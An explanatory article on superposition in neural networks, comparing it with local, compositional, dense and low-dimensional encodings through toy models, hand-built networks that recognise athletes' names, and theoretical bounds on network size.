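# Superposition and Other Encodings: How Neural Networks Store and Use What They Know, and How to Tell Which One a Network Uses

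## What superposition is, and what the other encodings are

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property has its own pattern of activity over several neurons, and the patterns share neurons. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. The idea comes from interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its answers.

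Besides using superposition, a network can reserve one neuron for each item, describe an item by combining a few general-purpose neurons, or record which item is present as a single number. All of these encodings can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so identifying which one a network uses requires evidence from inside the network. Different parts of the same network can use different encodings.

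### Features as directions

A simple network takes in a list of numbers, passes it through one or more hidden layers and outputs another list. A hidden layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum. In most work on superposition that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function between layers, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

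The outputs of a layer, called its activations, form a list with one number per neuron. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "the first name is Michael". The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in this space. When a feature is present with strength x, the activations shift by x along its direction, and when several features are present, their shifts add up. A later layer can recover a feature by measuring how far the activations lie along its direction. This measurement is a weighted sum, which a neuron can compute in one step. Any such recovery is called a readout, whether a later layer or an outside observer does it.

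Features with perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other when they are read out, but a space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network with more than n features must leave some out or let their directions overlap.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). The readout of the first feature is 1, which is correct, but the readouts of the second and third are each −0.5, although neither feature is present. This unwanted signal is called interference. A ReLU after the readout turns −0.5 into 0, which makes all three values correct. If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, so both come out at half their true strength. If all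 three are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input. If each of the three features is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 95 percent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the readout makes no error on them. If each is active on half of inputs, that share drops to 43 percent.

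### The 2022 toy model

The idea took its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which demonstrated it in small trained networks. The earliest version that Elhage and colleagues know of is Arora and colleagues' suggestion that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings.

Their network maps a list x of artificial features into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, and then approximates the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of biases. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between pairs of features. Formally, a linear representation is in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. The triangle above meets this definition because its WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else,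 so every row sums to zero, the matrix has no inverse, and no linear map can recover x.

When the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number of features it kept depended on how sparse they were. On dense inputs, it represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks of the same design without the final ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions.

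The reason lies in how training error depends on overlap. For the version without ReLU, the error behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows with every overlap, positive or negative, and in a linear network this penalty always cancels the gain from an extra feature. ReLU changes the balance. When only one feature is active, negative interference costs nothing, because ReLU removes it. Positive interference still costs something (neighbours in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31), but a small negative bias pushes it below zero, and slightly longer directions make up for what the bias takes from the true signal.

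The experimenters invented both the data and the features here, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The definition has held up better than any particular result. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, still describe superposition as linearly representing more concepts than there are neurons. They consider the evidence for it ample but write that a principled account of why it arises has been lacking.

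### Storing features and computing with them

People often conflate two claims about superposition. The first is that a network represents features in superposition, meaning that its activations hold more features than they have dimensions, and a readout can recover them. The five-feature experiment is about this kind of storage, since the features existed before they were compressed and the task was only to recover them. The second claim is that a network computes in superposition, meaning that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons, relying on few features being active at once.

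Elhage and colleagues tested the second claim with the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A trained network with three inputs and six neurons used two neurons for each input in this way. The researchers then trained a network with 100 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values if no neuron is shared between inputs. Each neuron handled one feature when the inputs were dense. When the inputs were sparse enough, neurons handled several features each, and the network usefully approximated the absolute value for more features than it had neurons. It is hard to say how much extra computation this is, because changing the sparsity changes the task, and errors at different sparsities are not comparable.

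These networks can share a neuron between two features by giving them unequal weights. Suppose a neuron receives feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, and passes its output to a's result with weight ½ and to b's result with weight 2. If a is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which contributes the correct 1 to a's result but adds an error of 4 to b's. If b is −1, the neuron outputs ½, which contributes the correct 1 to b's result and an error of only ¼ to a's. Nearly all the interference is therefore from a to b. A second neuron activates when a causes this error and subtracts heavily from b's result, and the ReLU at the output turns the resulting negative number into zero.

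Evidence that a network stores overlapping features is not evidence that it computes with them. For example, the vector that a language model looks up for each word may hold many overlapping features before any neuron has computed anything from it.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers who inspect individual neurons often find polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated things. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, and this made superposition an attractive explanation. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than it has neurons.

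Every neuron in a layer can take part in representing every input without any superposition, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Consider two features x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons that output A = 2 + x + y and B = 2 + x − y. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But (A + B)/2 − 2 equals x and (A − B)/2 equals y, whatever the value of the other feature. The two features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. There is also no non-linear computation, because both sums stay positive and ReLU never changes them.

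A neuron can also have a mixed response because the computation uses a combination of inputs. The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so a natural way to multiply two numbers is to have some neurons respond to their sum and others to their difference. An observer who varies x and y separately will find that each neuron responds to both. Other neurons may appear mixed because they respond to a single property that the observer has no word for.

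A network uses superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so checking for it requires a list of the features. The experimenter writes that list for a toy model, but nobody has one for a large network, and even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues adopted, with reservations, the working definition that a feature is anything to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

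### Sixteen coloured shapes

An example that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989 shows how much depends on that list. Olah (2023) used it in *Distributed Representations* to clarify the terms. A group of neurons, each either on or off, has to represent sixteen kinds of object, which come in four shapes and four colours.

The most direct solution is to use one neuron for each kind of object: one for red squares, one for blue circles, and so on. This is a local encoding, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines as one computing element for each entity. It needs sixteen neurons and can represent any collection of objects at once. A neuron in the next layer can also select any group of kinds, such as black circles and white triangles without white circles or black triangles. Olah warns that a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property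 from activations, would succeed in detecting "red" by adding up the four neurons for red objects, even though the code has no feature for redness.

A compositional code has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, and a red square switches on one of each. Eight neurons can therefore represent all sixteen combinations, including ones that never appeared in training, such as a green triangle. But the code cannot distinguish a red square next to a blue circle from a blue square next to a red circle, because both pairs switch on the same four neurons. A single neuron reading this code also cannot make the selection described in the last paragraph. Whatever its weights, its scores for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as its scores for a white circle and a black triangle, so the first two scores cannot both exceed a threshold unless at least one of the second two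 does too.

This code uses eight neurons to represent sixteen kinds of object, each a combination of one of four colours and one of four shapes. Olah counts the colours and shapes as the features, so each feature has its own neuron and the code does not use superposition. It would appear to use superposition if each kind of object were counted as a feature, because there would then be more features than neurons.

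Four neurons can represent 16 kinds of object if each on-off pattern stands for one kind, since 2⁴ = 16. In this dense code, each kind has a codeword, the set of neurons that respond to it. If the codeword for red squares is neurons 1 and 3, adding those two outputs and subtracting the other two gives 2 for a red square and at most 1 for anything else, so a readout with a threshold can identify red squares. Olah considers this the maximum degree of superposition. But if the network assigns codewords arbitrarily, most colours and shapes cannot be picked out by any weighted sum of the outputs. Two objects at once cause a worse problem. If one activates neurons 1 and 3 and the other activates neuron 2, the combined pattern is neurons 1, 2 and 3, which is the codeword for a third kind of object.

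Olah argues that the compositional and the dense code save neurons in two different ways that compete for the same set of states, so these codes do not form a single scale from less to more "distributed". Four on-off neurons, for example, have sixteen states. A network can use these states to represent either four independent properties in every possible combination or sixteen unrelated items that never occur together, but not both. Descriptions of distributed representations sometimes say that they both generalise to new combinations and hold more features than neurons, but the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition.

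Sparsity allows a compromise. A hundred yes-or-no features would need 2¹⁰⁰ states if they could combine freely. If no more than two are ever active together, there are only 5,051 combinations, and thirteen on-off neurons have enough states (8,192) to represent them all. But a later layer must still be able to read the result, which counting states doesn't establish. Another of Thorpe's codes mixes the two strategies by having colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. Green might be neurons A and B active together, and square might be D and E.

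The remaining alternative, a low-dimensional encoding, uses values other than on and off. It places many items at different positions along one or a few dimensions, instead of giving each its own direction. For example, if the colours and the shapes are each numbered 0 to 3, a single neuron can output t = 4 × colour + shape, which gives every kind of object its own value from 0 to 15. A triangle (shape 2) in colour 2 gives t = 10. Reading out one kind of object then takes more work. One threshold on t can only divide the line into a lower and an upper part, so it cannot isolate the value 10. Three ReLU neurons can, because ReLU(t − 9) − 2·ReLU(t − 10) + ReLU(t − 11) equals 1 at t = 10 and 0 at every other whole number. The code fails when two objects are present at once, because their values add up to either the value of some other object or a number above 15.

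Elhage and colleagues describe a related encoding, in which a network packs two continuous numbers into one by rounding the first to a coarse grid and using the gaps for the second. They doubt that large networks do this widely. The network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, the steep functions involved would probably be hard to learn in training, and the packing and unpacking would take up neurons that could be better used for superposition. They present this as intuition and call for experiments. On a small enough task, the one-number code is a viable alternative to superposition. For example, a network can recognise a list of full names with either encoding.

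## Two ways for a small network to recognise the same names

In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Rick and Kyle describe two small networks they built by hand to recognise eight famous athletes by name. One uses six shared neurons, while the other needs only two neurons and no superposition. A third network, which they trained on the same task, mixed the two methods.

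The eight athletes include Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning, Lionel Messi and Michael Jordan. The input is a list of sixteen numbers, one for each first name and one for each last name. The numbers for the two names in the input are 1, and the other fourteen are 0. The network has to accept the eight real athletes and reject the other 56 of the 64 possible combinations of a first and last name, such as Peyton Ruth. Since every name belongs to some athlete, the network has to check whether the two names belong together.

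No weighted sum of the inputs can make this check, for the same reason that no single neuron can select only black circles and white triangles from the compositional code for coloured shapes. If the sums for Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning both exceed a threshold, the sum for at least one of Babe Manning and Peyton Ruth does too. A single hidden neuron doesn't help either, because ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so any solution needs at least two neurons.

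The most direct solution is a local encoding with eight neurons, one for each athlete. The neuron for Babe Ruth computes ReLU(Babe + Ruth − 1), where each name stands for its input value. This equals 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise.

### Six neurons that add their votes

In the first hand-built network, each neuron responds to four athletes instead of one. Neuron 1 computes

ReLU(Babe + Serena + Peyton + Lionel + Ruth + Williams + Manning + Messi − 1)

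The result is 1 − 1 = 0 if only one of the two input names is on this list, and 1 if both are. The neuron therefore responds to four athletes and also to the twelve wrong combinations of their names. The other five neurons work the same way with different lists. *Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) uses a more general form of this neuron, which checks whether at least two inputs from its subset are active.

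Each athlete is on the lists of three neurons, which form the athlete's codeword. Babe Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Peyton Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan has 4, 5 and 6. The output for "famous" is the number of active neurons minus 2.5. The network accepts the name if this output is above zero, which requires at least three active neurons.

| Input | Neurons with the first name | Neurons with the last name | Active neurons | Output | Verdict |
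|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | not famous |

The codewords follow a binary pattern. Neurons 1 and 4 share no athletes and together cover all eight, as do neurons 2 and 5, and neurons 3 and 6. Each pair therefore represents one bit, a property with two possible values. If neurons 1, 2 and 3 stand for 1 and neurons 4, 5 and 6 for 0, then Babe and Ruth both have the code 111, Peyton and Manning have 101, and Michael and Jordan have 000.

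Neuron 1 is active when both names have 1 as their first bit, and neuron 4 is active when both have 0. If the names agree on the first bit, exactly one of these neurons is active, and otherwise neither is. The number of active neurons is therefore the number of bits on which the two names agree. Both neurons are necessary, because with neurons 1, 2 and 3 alone, Michael Jordan would activate none, just like Babe Jordan.

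The same rule gives the output for every wrong combination. For any first name, three of the seven wrong last names match it on two bits, three on one bit, and one on none. So of the 56 wrong combinations, 24 score −0.5, 24 score −1.5, and 8 score −2.5. Rick and Kyle see these differences as a toy example of a model that is wrong with varying confidence, which they think may bear on hallucination in larger models. In this network, the differences come only from the choice of codewords. Peyton Ruth is a near miss because Manning and Ruth happen to have similar codes, and a different assignment of codes would have produced other near misses.

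With k bits, the method can recognise 2ᵏ athletes using 2k neurons and an output bias of −(k − 0.5). For four athletes it needs four neurons, which is no better than one neuron per athlete. For 64 athletes it needs 12, and for about a million it needs 40. The weights store which names belong together, and the number of weights still grows with the list.

Six neurons could recognise more than eight athletes. There are 20 ways to choose three neurons out of six, and any two of these sets share at most two neurons. Each of 20 athletes could therefore have their own set without changing the biases, because only a matching first and last name would get three votes. With twelve neurons and codewords of six, the number of athletes rises from 64 to 924. Rick and Kyle's binary pattern has less capacity but makes the network easier to understand.

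### Two neurons that detect a mismatch

The second hand-built network gives each first name a different score and its matching last name the opposite score. Babe has +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton has +2 and Manning −2, and Michael has +3 and Jordan −3. The network adds the scores of the two names it receives, and the sum s is zero only if they belong together.

One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s). A positive output from either counts towards "not famous". For Peyton Manning, s is 2 − 2 = 0, so neither neuron is active and the network accepts the name. For Peyton Ruth, s is 2 − 1 = 1, so the first neuron outputs 1. (Rick and Kyle's table lists the two outputs the other way round, which does not affect the result.) For Babe Jordan, s is 1 − 3 = −2, so the second neuron outputs 2. The two outputs always sum to |s|, and with whole-number scores the network can accept a name whenever 0.5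 − |s| is above zero.

The two neurons receive the sums s and −s. If we plot one sum against the other, all 64 combinations fall on a straight line, with the eight athletes at the centre and the wrong combinations on both sides. As with the numbered shapes, one threshold cannot isolate a point in the middle of the line. The two ReLU functions bend the line at its centre, so the wrong combinations on both sides move in directions that count against the name.

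This is a low-dimensional encoding because the network reduces each combination to one number. Two neurons are enough for a list of any length, but the weights must be more precise as the list grows. The network also works only if the scores differ. If Babe and Peyton both had +1, Peyton's score would cancel Ruth's, and the network would accept Peyton Ruth.

### Names that belong to more than one athlete

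Rick and Kyle note that the two-neuron network works only if no first or last name appears in more than one pair. Suppose it has to accept the athletes Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan. Michael's score must cancel Jordan's in one name and Phelps's in another, so Jordan and Phelps must have the same score. DeAndre's score must cancel Jordan's, so it also cancels Phelps's. A network that accepts all three athletes therefore also accepts DeAndre Phelps.

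A looser rule avoids this error. If Michael and Jordan have the score 0 and DeAndre and Phelps have the score 1, the three athletes give sums of 0, 1 and 1, while DeAndre Phelps gives 2. A network that accepts every sum between −1.5 and 1.5 classifies all four correctly. But this rule fails on other lists, for example if Michael has three last names and each of them also belongs to a different first name. All three last names must give an accepted sum with Michael, so their scores differ by at most the width of the accepted range. Any first name that gives an accepted sum with the middle one therefore also does so with at least one of the outer two, and the network accepts a person who isn't on the list.

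The six-neuron network has the same problem if each name has a single codeword. Two names produce three votes only if their codewords are identical, so Michael, Jordan, Phelps and DeAndre would all need the same one. The additive method can fix this without extra neurons by assigning a codeword to each athlete instead and putting each shared name on the lists of all the neurons its athletes use.

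For example, suppose Michael Jordan keeps neurons 4, 5 and 6, Michael Phelps gets 3, 4 and 5, and DeAndre Jordan gets 2, 4 and 6. Phelps and DeAndre Jordan replace two other athletes, so there are still eight. Michael is now on the lists of neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6, and Jordan is on those of 2, 4, 5 and 6. Each of the three athletes gets three votes. The wrong combination DeAndre Phelps gets only one, from neuron 4, and every other wrong combination gets at most two. This works because athletes who share a name also share two of their three neurons. A name shared by many athletes would be on so many lists that it would match other names by accident, so the network would need more neurons.

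### What training produced

Rick and Kyle designed the six-neuron network first, then trained a network with one hidden layer of six neurons to see whether it would learn the same additive method. Six neurons are enough for that method, and the researchers expected the network to have little room for anything else. Instead, it learned a hybrid. A couple of neurons increased the output for famous names, as Rick and Kyle had predicted. Others worked in pairs to reduce the output for wrong combinations, using scores that cancel when the first and last names match. Rick and Kyle had not anticipated this second method, and they built the two-neuron network to show it on its own.

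Both kinds of vote can contribute to the same output, and neither kind has to solve the whole task. A four-neuron network makes this concrete. It keeps neurons 1 and 4 from the additive network, which together give one vote if the names agree on the first bit. It adds two subtractive neurons, but with only four different scores for the eight athletes, so that Babe and Michael can both have +1 and Ruth and Jordan can both have −1. Peyton keeps +2. The output is the additive vote minus the mismatch minus 0.5:

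- Babe Ruth gets 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the network accepts the name.
- Babe Jordan gets 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The scores cancel, but the names disagree on the first bit.
- Peyton Ruth gets 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The names agree on the first bit, but their scores don't cancel.

This network classifies all 64 combinations correctly if no two athletes on the same additive neuron's list have the same score. On their own, the two additive neurons would accept 32 combinations, 24 of them wrongly, and the two subtractive neurons would accept 16, 8 of them wrongly.

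An investigator who found only the additive neurons in such a network could describe them correctly and still misunderstand how the network rejects most wrong names. Even if some neurons use one mechanism, others in the same layer may use a different one. The investigator therefore also has to check whether the neurons they have explained account for the network's whole output, for example by switching those neurons off and comparing the result with a prediction.

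Rick and Kyle show that training can produce a hybrid on this task. They do not report how many six-neuron networks they trained or how often each mixture appeared, so we can't estimate from their result how common hybrids are. A different starting point or training procedure might favour one of the pure methods.

They also trained networks with only two neurons, using LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small constant c instead of setting them to zero. The subtractive method still works because the outputs for s and −s add up to (1 − c)|s|, which is zero for a match and positive for any mismatch.

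When Rick and Kyle initialised the two neurons with negative scores, training reliably produced a network that recognised the names. Without this, training could get stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Training could still succeed with aggressive cosine annealing, which varies the size of the training steps along a cosine curve, or with the randomness of updating the weights on small batches of examples.

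Of the two methods, only the subtractive one could succeed here, because two neurons can distinguish at most two athletes by the additive method. The experiment therefore indicates that training can find the subtractive solution, but not which solution it tends to find when both are possible. The six-neuron result is better evidence on that question, because the network used subtractive neurons even though the additive method was available.

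Rick and Kyle then tested whether the two-neuron solution was stable. They added random noise to every learned parameter, in proportion to the parameter's size. Noise of about 10 percent was enough to lower the network's accuracy, but further training restored the perfect solution. With more noise, recovery became increasingly difficult. They conclude that the solution is stable and that training can reach it, though not always easily.

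The drop in accuracy is unsurprising because the network relies on exact cancellation. If the scores run from 1 to 8, noise of 10 percent typically shifts a score of 8 by 0.8, which is most of the distance to the next athlete's score. Rick and Kyle do not report testing the additive network with noise, so their experiment does not show which method tolerates noise better.

### Identity information

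Rick and Kyle conclude from these experiments that superposition is one of several strategies a network can use, and that a network can combine it with encodings that avoid superposition. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the pure additive method occurs in practice, particularly in networks that must identify which person they have recognised.

They argue that the subtractive method discards identity information. Both of its neurons output 0 for all eight athletes, including Peyton Manning. A later layer that receives only these outputs can detect that the name is famous but not whose name it is. This would be a problem for a language model that then has to state the person's sport or birthplace. In the additive network, each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. A later neuron can recognise Peyton Manning by adding the outputs of neurons 1, 3 and 5, subtracting 2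 and applying ReLU. The result is 1 for Peyton Manning and 0 for the other 63 combinations.

The subtractive method can still work when later layers need to know which athlete was named. Two neurons would check the name, and a third could identify the athlete by outputting the first name's score, which is different for each athlete. Later layers may also have access to the original input, in which case the recognition step doesn't need to preserve the identity.

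The additive network's identity information also has limits. Suppose a later neuron should respond to some of the eight athletes and not to the others. There are 256 ways to divide them, but a single threshold on the six outputs can produce only 104. For example, it cannot select just Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan. Their codewords together include every neuron once, and so do those of Peyton Manning and the athlete with neurons 2, 4 and 6. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so a threshold cannot accept both athletes in the first pair and reject both in the second. With a local encoding, a single threshold can produce all 256 divisions.

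Some evidence from another task suggests that training can produce codewords. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network trained to compute more ReLU functions than it has hidden neurons, which assigns each feature a sparse binary codeword. This makes Rick and Kyle's conjecture more plausible, but the paper does not test whether the need for identity information favours such codes.

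### Whether the additive network uses superposition

Rick and Kyle present the six-neuron network as an example of computation in superposition because it spreads eight facts over six neurons. In this description, each athlete is a feature, and the features share neurons. The two votes for Peyton Ruth are interference, since they come from neurons that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share.

The same network can also be described without superposition, though Rick and Kyle do not discuss this description. Each neuron checks whether both names have a particular value of a particular bit. Three bits with two values each require six checks, so each of the six neurons does one. The two votes for Peyton Ruth are then a correct count of the bits on which the names agree. In this description, the network uses a compositional code like the one Olah describes for coloured shapes, but with three attributes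 of two values each.

Whether the network meets a formal definition of superposition depends on what we count as its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a given type can recover each of them to a given accuracy. If the features are the eight athletes, the network meets this definition for decoders that end in a ReLU, because the codewords overlap and the formula for recognising Peyton Manning works for every other athlete using that athlete's three neurons. If the features are the six bit values, the network does not meet the definition, because each value has its own neuron and their directions are therefore perpendicular.

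The eight athletes are clearly not in superposition in the subtractive network under this definition. They all produce the same hidden activations, (0, 0), so no decoder can use those activations to tell them apart. A looser definition, such as storing more facts than there are neurons, would wrongly count this network as using superposition, since it can handle a list of any length with two neurons.

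The responses of individual neurons don't settle the question either. Neuron 1 in the additive network responds to a baseball player, a tennis player and two players of different kinds of football, which makes it look polysemantic. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (LawrenceC, 2024) lists compositional codes among the possible causes of polysemanticity other than superposition. Neuron 1 looks arbitrary partly because there is no familiar name for the group of athletes on its list. Suppose four of the athletes played baseball, four played football, and neuron 1 had the baseball players on its list. An observer would probably call it a baseball neuron and see no superposition, although the network would do the same arithmetic.

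The choice of description does not change the network's outputs, but it affects what an investigator looks for and how they interpret the result. Someone who expects superposition will search six neurons for eight overlapping directions, while someone who expects a compositional code will search for six separate checks. If the bits are the features, the hand-built network is not an example of computation in superposition, and additive neurons of the same kind in a trained network are not evidence for it. Researchers disagree similarly about much larger networks. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

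One way to choose between the descriptions is to examine how later layers use the activations. Shi and colleagues note that a feature that fits a description in words may not be one the network uses. The additive network's output uses only the number of votes, not the athletes or the individual bits. We would have good reason to count the athletes as features if a later layer used the codewords to retrieve a different fact about each athlete, or to count the bits as features if it used them separately. Rick and Kyle's task provides no such evidence because it ends with the verdict "famous" or "not famous".

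## What theory says each encoding costs

To recognise 64 athletes by name, the additive method needs twelve neurons and the subtractive method needs two. Theorists have worked out how the required network size grows for more general tasks. They can write down weights that solve a task and measure the size of that network, which gives an upper bound on the size required. They can also prove that no network below a certain size can solve the task, which gives a lower bound. Neither bound describes what training produces. Training may never find suitable weights even when they exist, and a trained network can be much larger than the minimum.

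Most of these results describe how the resources an encoding needs grow with the size of the task, leaving out constant factors. An upper bound "of order √m" is some constant times √m. The notation Õ(√m) also leaves out powers of log m, which can be large.

### Computing the AND of every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that receives m yes-or-no features, at most s of them active, and must compute the AND of every pair. The task comes from an earlier forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. The network succeeds if, for each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is within a small error ε of the correct value, 0 or 1. A local encoding computes each pair's AND with its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it uses 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

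The construction by Hänni and colleagues shares neurons between pairs:

1. Each of d neurons reads a random subset of the inputs. Any given input belongs to the subset with probability p and then has weight 1.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 if at most one input in its subset is active. Otherwise it outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus 1.
3. To read out the AND of two inputs, one averages the outputs of all neurons that read both.

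Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and p is 0.05. Then about 25 neurons read any given pair, because 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. If three inputs are active, the average for a pair depends on how many of them belong to it:

- If both inputs in the pair are active, every one of the 25 neurons outputs at least 1. The third active input adds 1 to about 5 percent of them, so the average is about 1.05 instead of 1.
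- If only one input in the pair is active, a neuron responds only if it also reads one of the other two active inputs. The average is about 0.10 instead of 0.
- If neither is active, a neuron has to read at least two of the three active inputs, and the average is about 0.007.

A threshold of 0.5 separates the true ANDs from the false ones only if the inputs are sparse. With 20 active inputs, a pair with only one active member would average about 0.95 and be mistaken for a true AND.

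These figures are averages over the random subsets, and by chance a pair may have many neurons that read the same third input. To rule this out for all pairs at once, Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, so that about log⁴m neurons read each pair. The error then shrinks in proportion to log⁴m/√d, and for a fixed s, on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough. Any power of log m eventually grows more slowly than m, so for large m the network has far fewer neurons than pairs.

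This happens only when m is very large. With natural logarithms, log⁸m is about 5.2 million for m = 1,000, ten times the number of pairs, even before dividing by ε². Smaller networks may work well, as the example suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The neuron count also leaves out the readout's weights. The readout has a separate set for each of the 499,500 pairs, and Hänni and colleagues do not count these towards the size of the network.

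They also prove that random weights can do the same job. Suppose each neuron's weights from two inputs are random positive or negative numbers. When both inputs are active, weights with the same sign add up to a large positive or negative sum, and ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. Weights with opposite signs partly cancel. Neurons with matching signs therefore have a higher average output than neurons with opposite signs, and subtracting the second average from the first gives a signal for the AND. When only one input is active, the two averages are about equal.

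This makes it more plausible that real networks contain such codes, because training starts from random weights. It also means a probe may find the AND of two features in a layer even if no later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn against treating a successful probe as strong evidence that a network uses a concept.

### Inputs that already overlap

In a deep network, the m features usually come from a layer with fewer than m neurons, so their directions overlap. The next layer first has to read them out, and the best linear readout has an error of order 1/√d for each feature. Reading out the features and adding up a subset are both weighted sums, so a single set of weights can do both.

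The difficulty is that each neuron adds up pm readouts, nearly all of them for absent features, and each contributes a small error. Errors with random signs partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number. Ignoring logarithms, p is about 1/√d, and the total error is

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This stays small only if d is larger than about m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give the number of neurons as Õ(m^(2/3)), which is 10,000 for a million features, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. One theorem in their paper has √m instead, but the abstract and the result for deep networks both have m^(2/3), which agrees with the estimate above.

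### Why depth requires error correction

A layer that computes ANDs can represent more complicated functions as weighted sums. For example, "a or b" is a + b − ab, where ab is the AND. But a circuit with L layers of logic gates can require ANDs of up to 2ᴸ inputs, and the width of a single-layer version grows exponentially with L. Using one network layer for each layer of gates takes fewer neurons.

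The errors then pass from layer to layer. If an error starts at 0.01 and each layer triples it, it reaches 0.27 after three layers and 0.81 after four, by which point an absent feature looks present.

Hänni and colleagues solve this by adding an error-correction layer after each layer of gates. It rounds values with steps built from ReLUs, such as

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

which is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. The layer assigns each feature a new random codeword, in which a small share of the neurons have the value +1 or −1 and all others have 0, and adds up the codewords of the active features. Without interference, each neuron would receive a whole number. If the errors that reach a neuron add up to less than 1/3, rounding restores that number exactly. An error of 0.27 can therefore still be removed, but an error of 0.81 would become a permanent mistake.

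The steps stop at −2 and 2, so the sum can still be wrong where three or more active features share a neuron. This is rare if few features are active. With these layers, a network of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) and depth 2L can compute a circuit with L layers of m gates each, on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep every layer of the circuit sparse.

The argument for error correction is strong for features that are either present or absent. But if a feature can take any value, 0.27 may be its true value, and rounding would lose that value. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use continuous features, or features that are often active. If a language model corrects errors this way, small changes to its activations should barely affect its output, and experimenters can measure whether they do.

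### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024, revised February 2026) proved the first lower bounds for computation in superposition. Their argument starts by counting the different tasks that one network design must be able to perform. If its parameters take up B bits in total, they have at most 2ᴮ settings, so the design can perform at most 2ᴮ different tasks.

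Suppose the network must compute m′ ANDs and output them in a given order. Each of the m′! possible orders is a different task, so the parameters must take up at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. This holds for any activation function and any arrangement of neurons.

A version of the bound also covers networks that make mistakes. Adler and Shavit choose a large collection of tasks that differ from one another on many inputs, so even a network that gets some answers wrong can match only one of them. Error-correcting codes work the same way, using messages that differ enough to be told apart after some damage.

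If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′. If these parameters form a fixed number of n × n matrices, where n is the number of neurons, then n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′).

For a million ANDs, the minimum is log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, which would fill a square matrix with about 1,520 neurons on each side. A local encoding would use a million neurons. If the network may be wrong on 10 percent of the test inputs, the minimum is still about 14.5 million bits.

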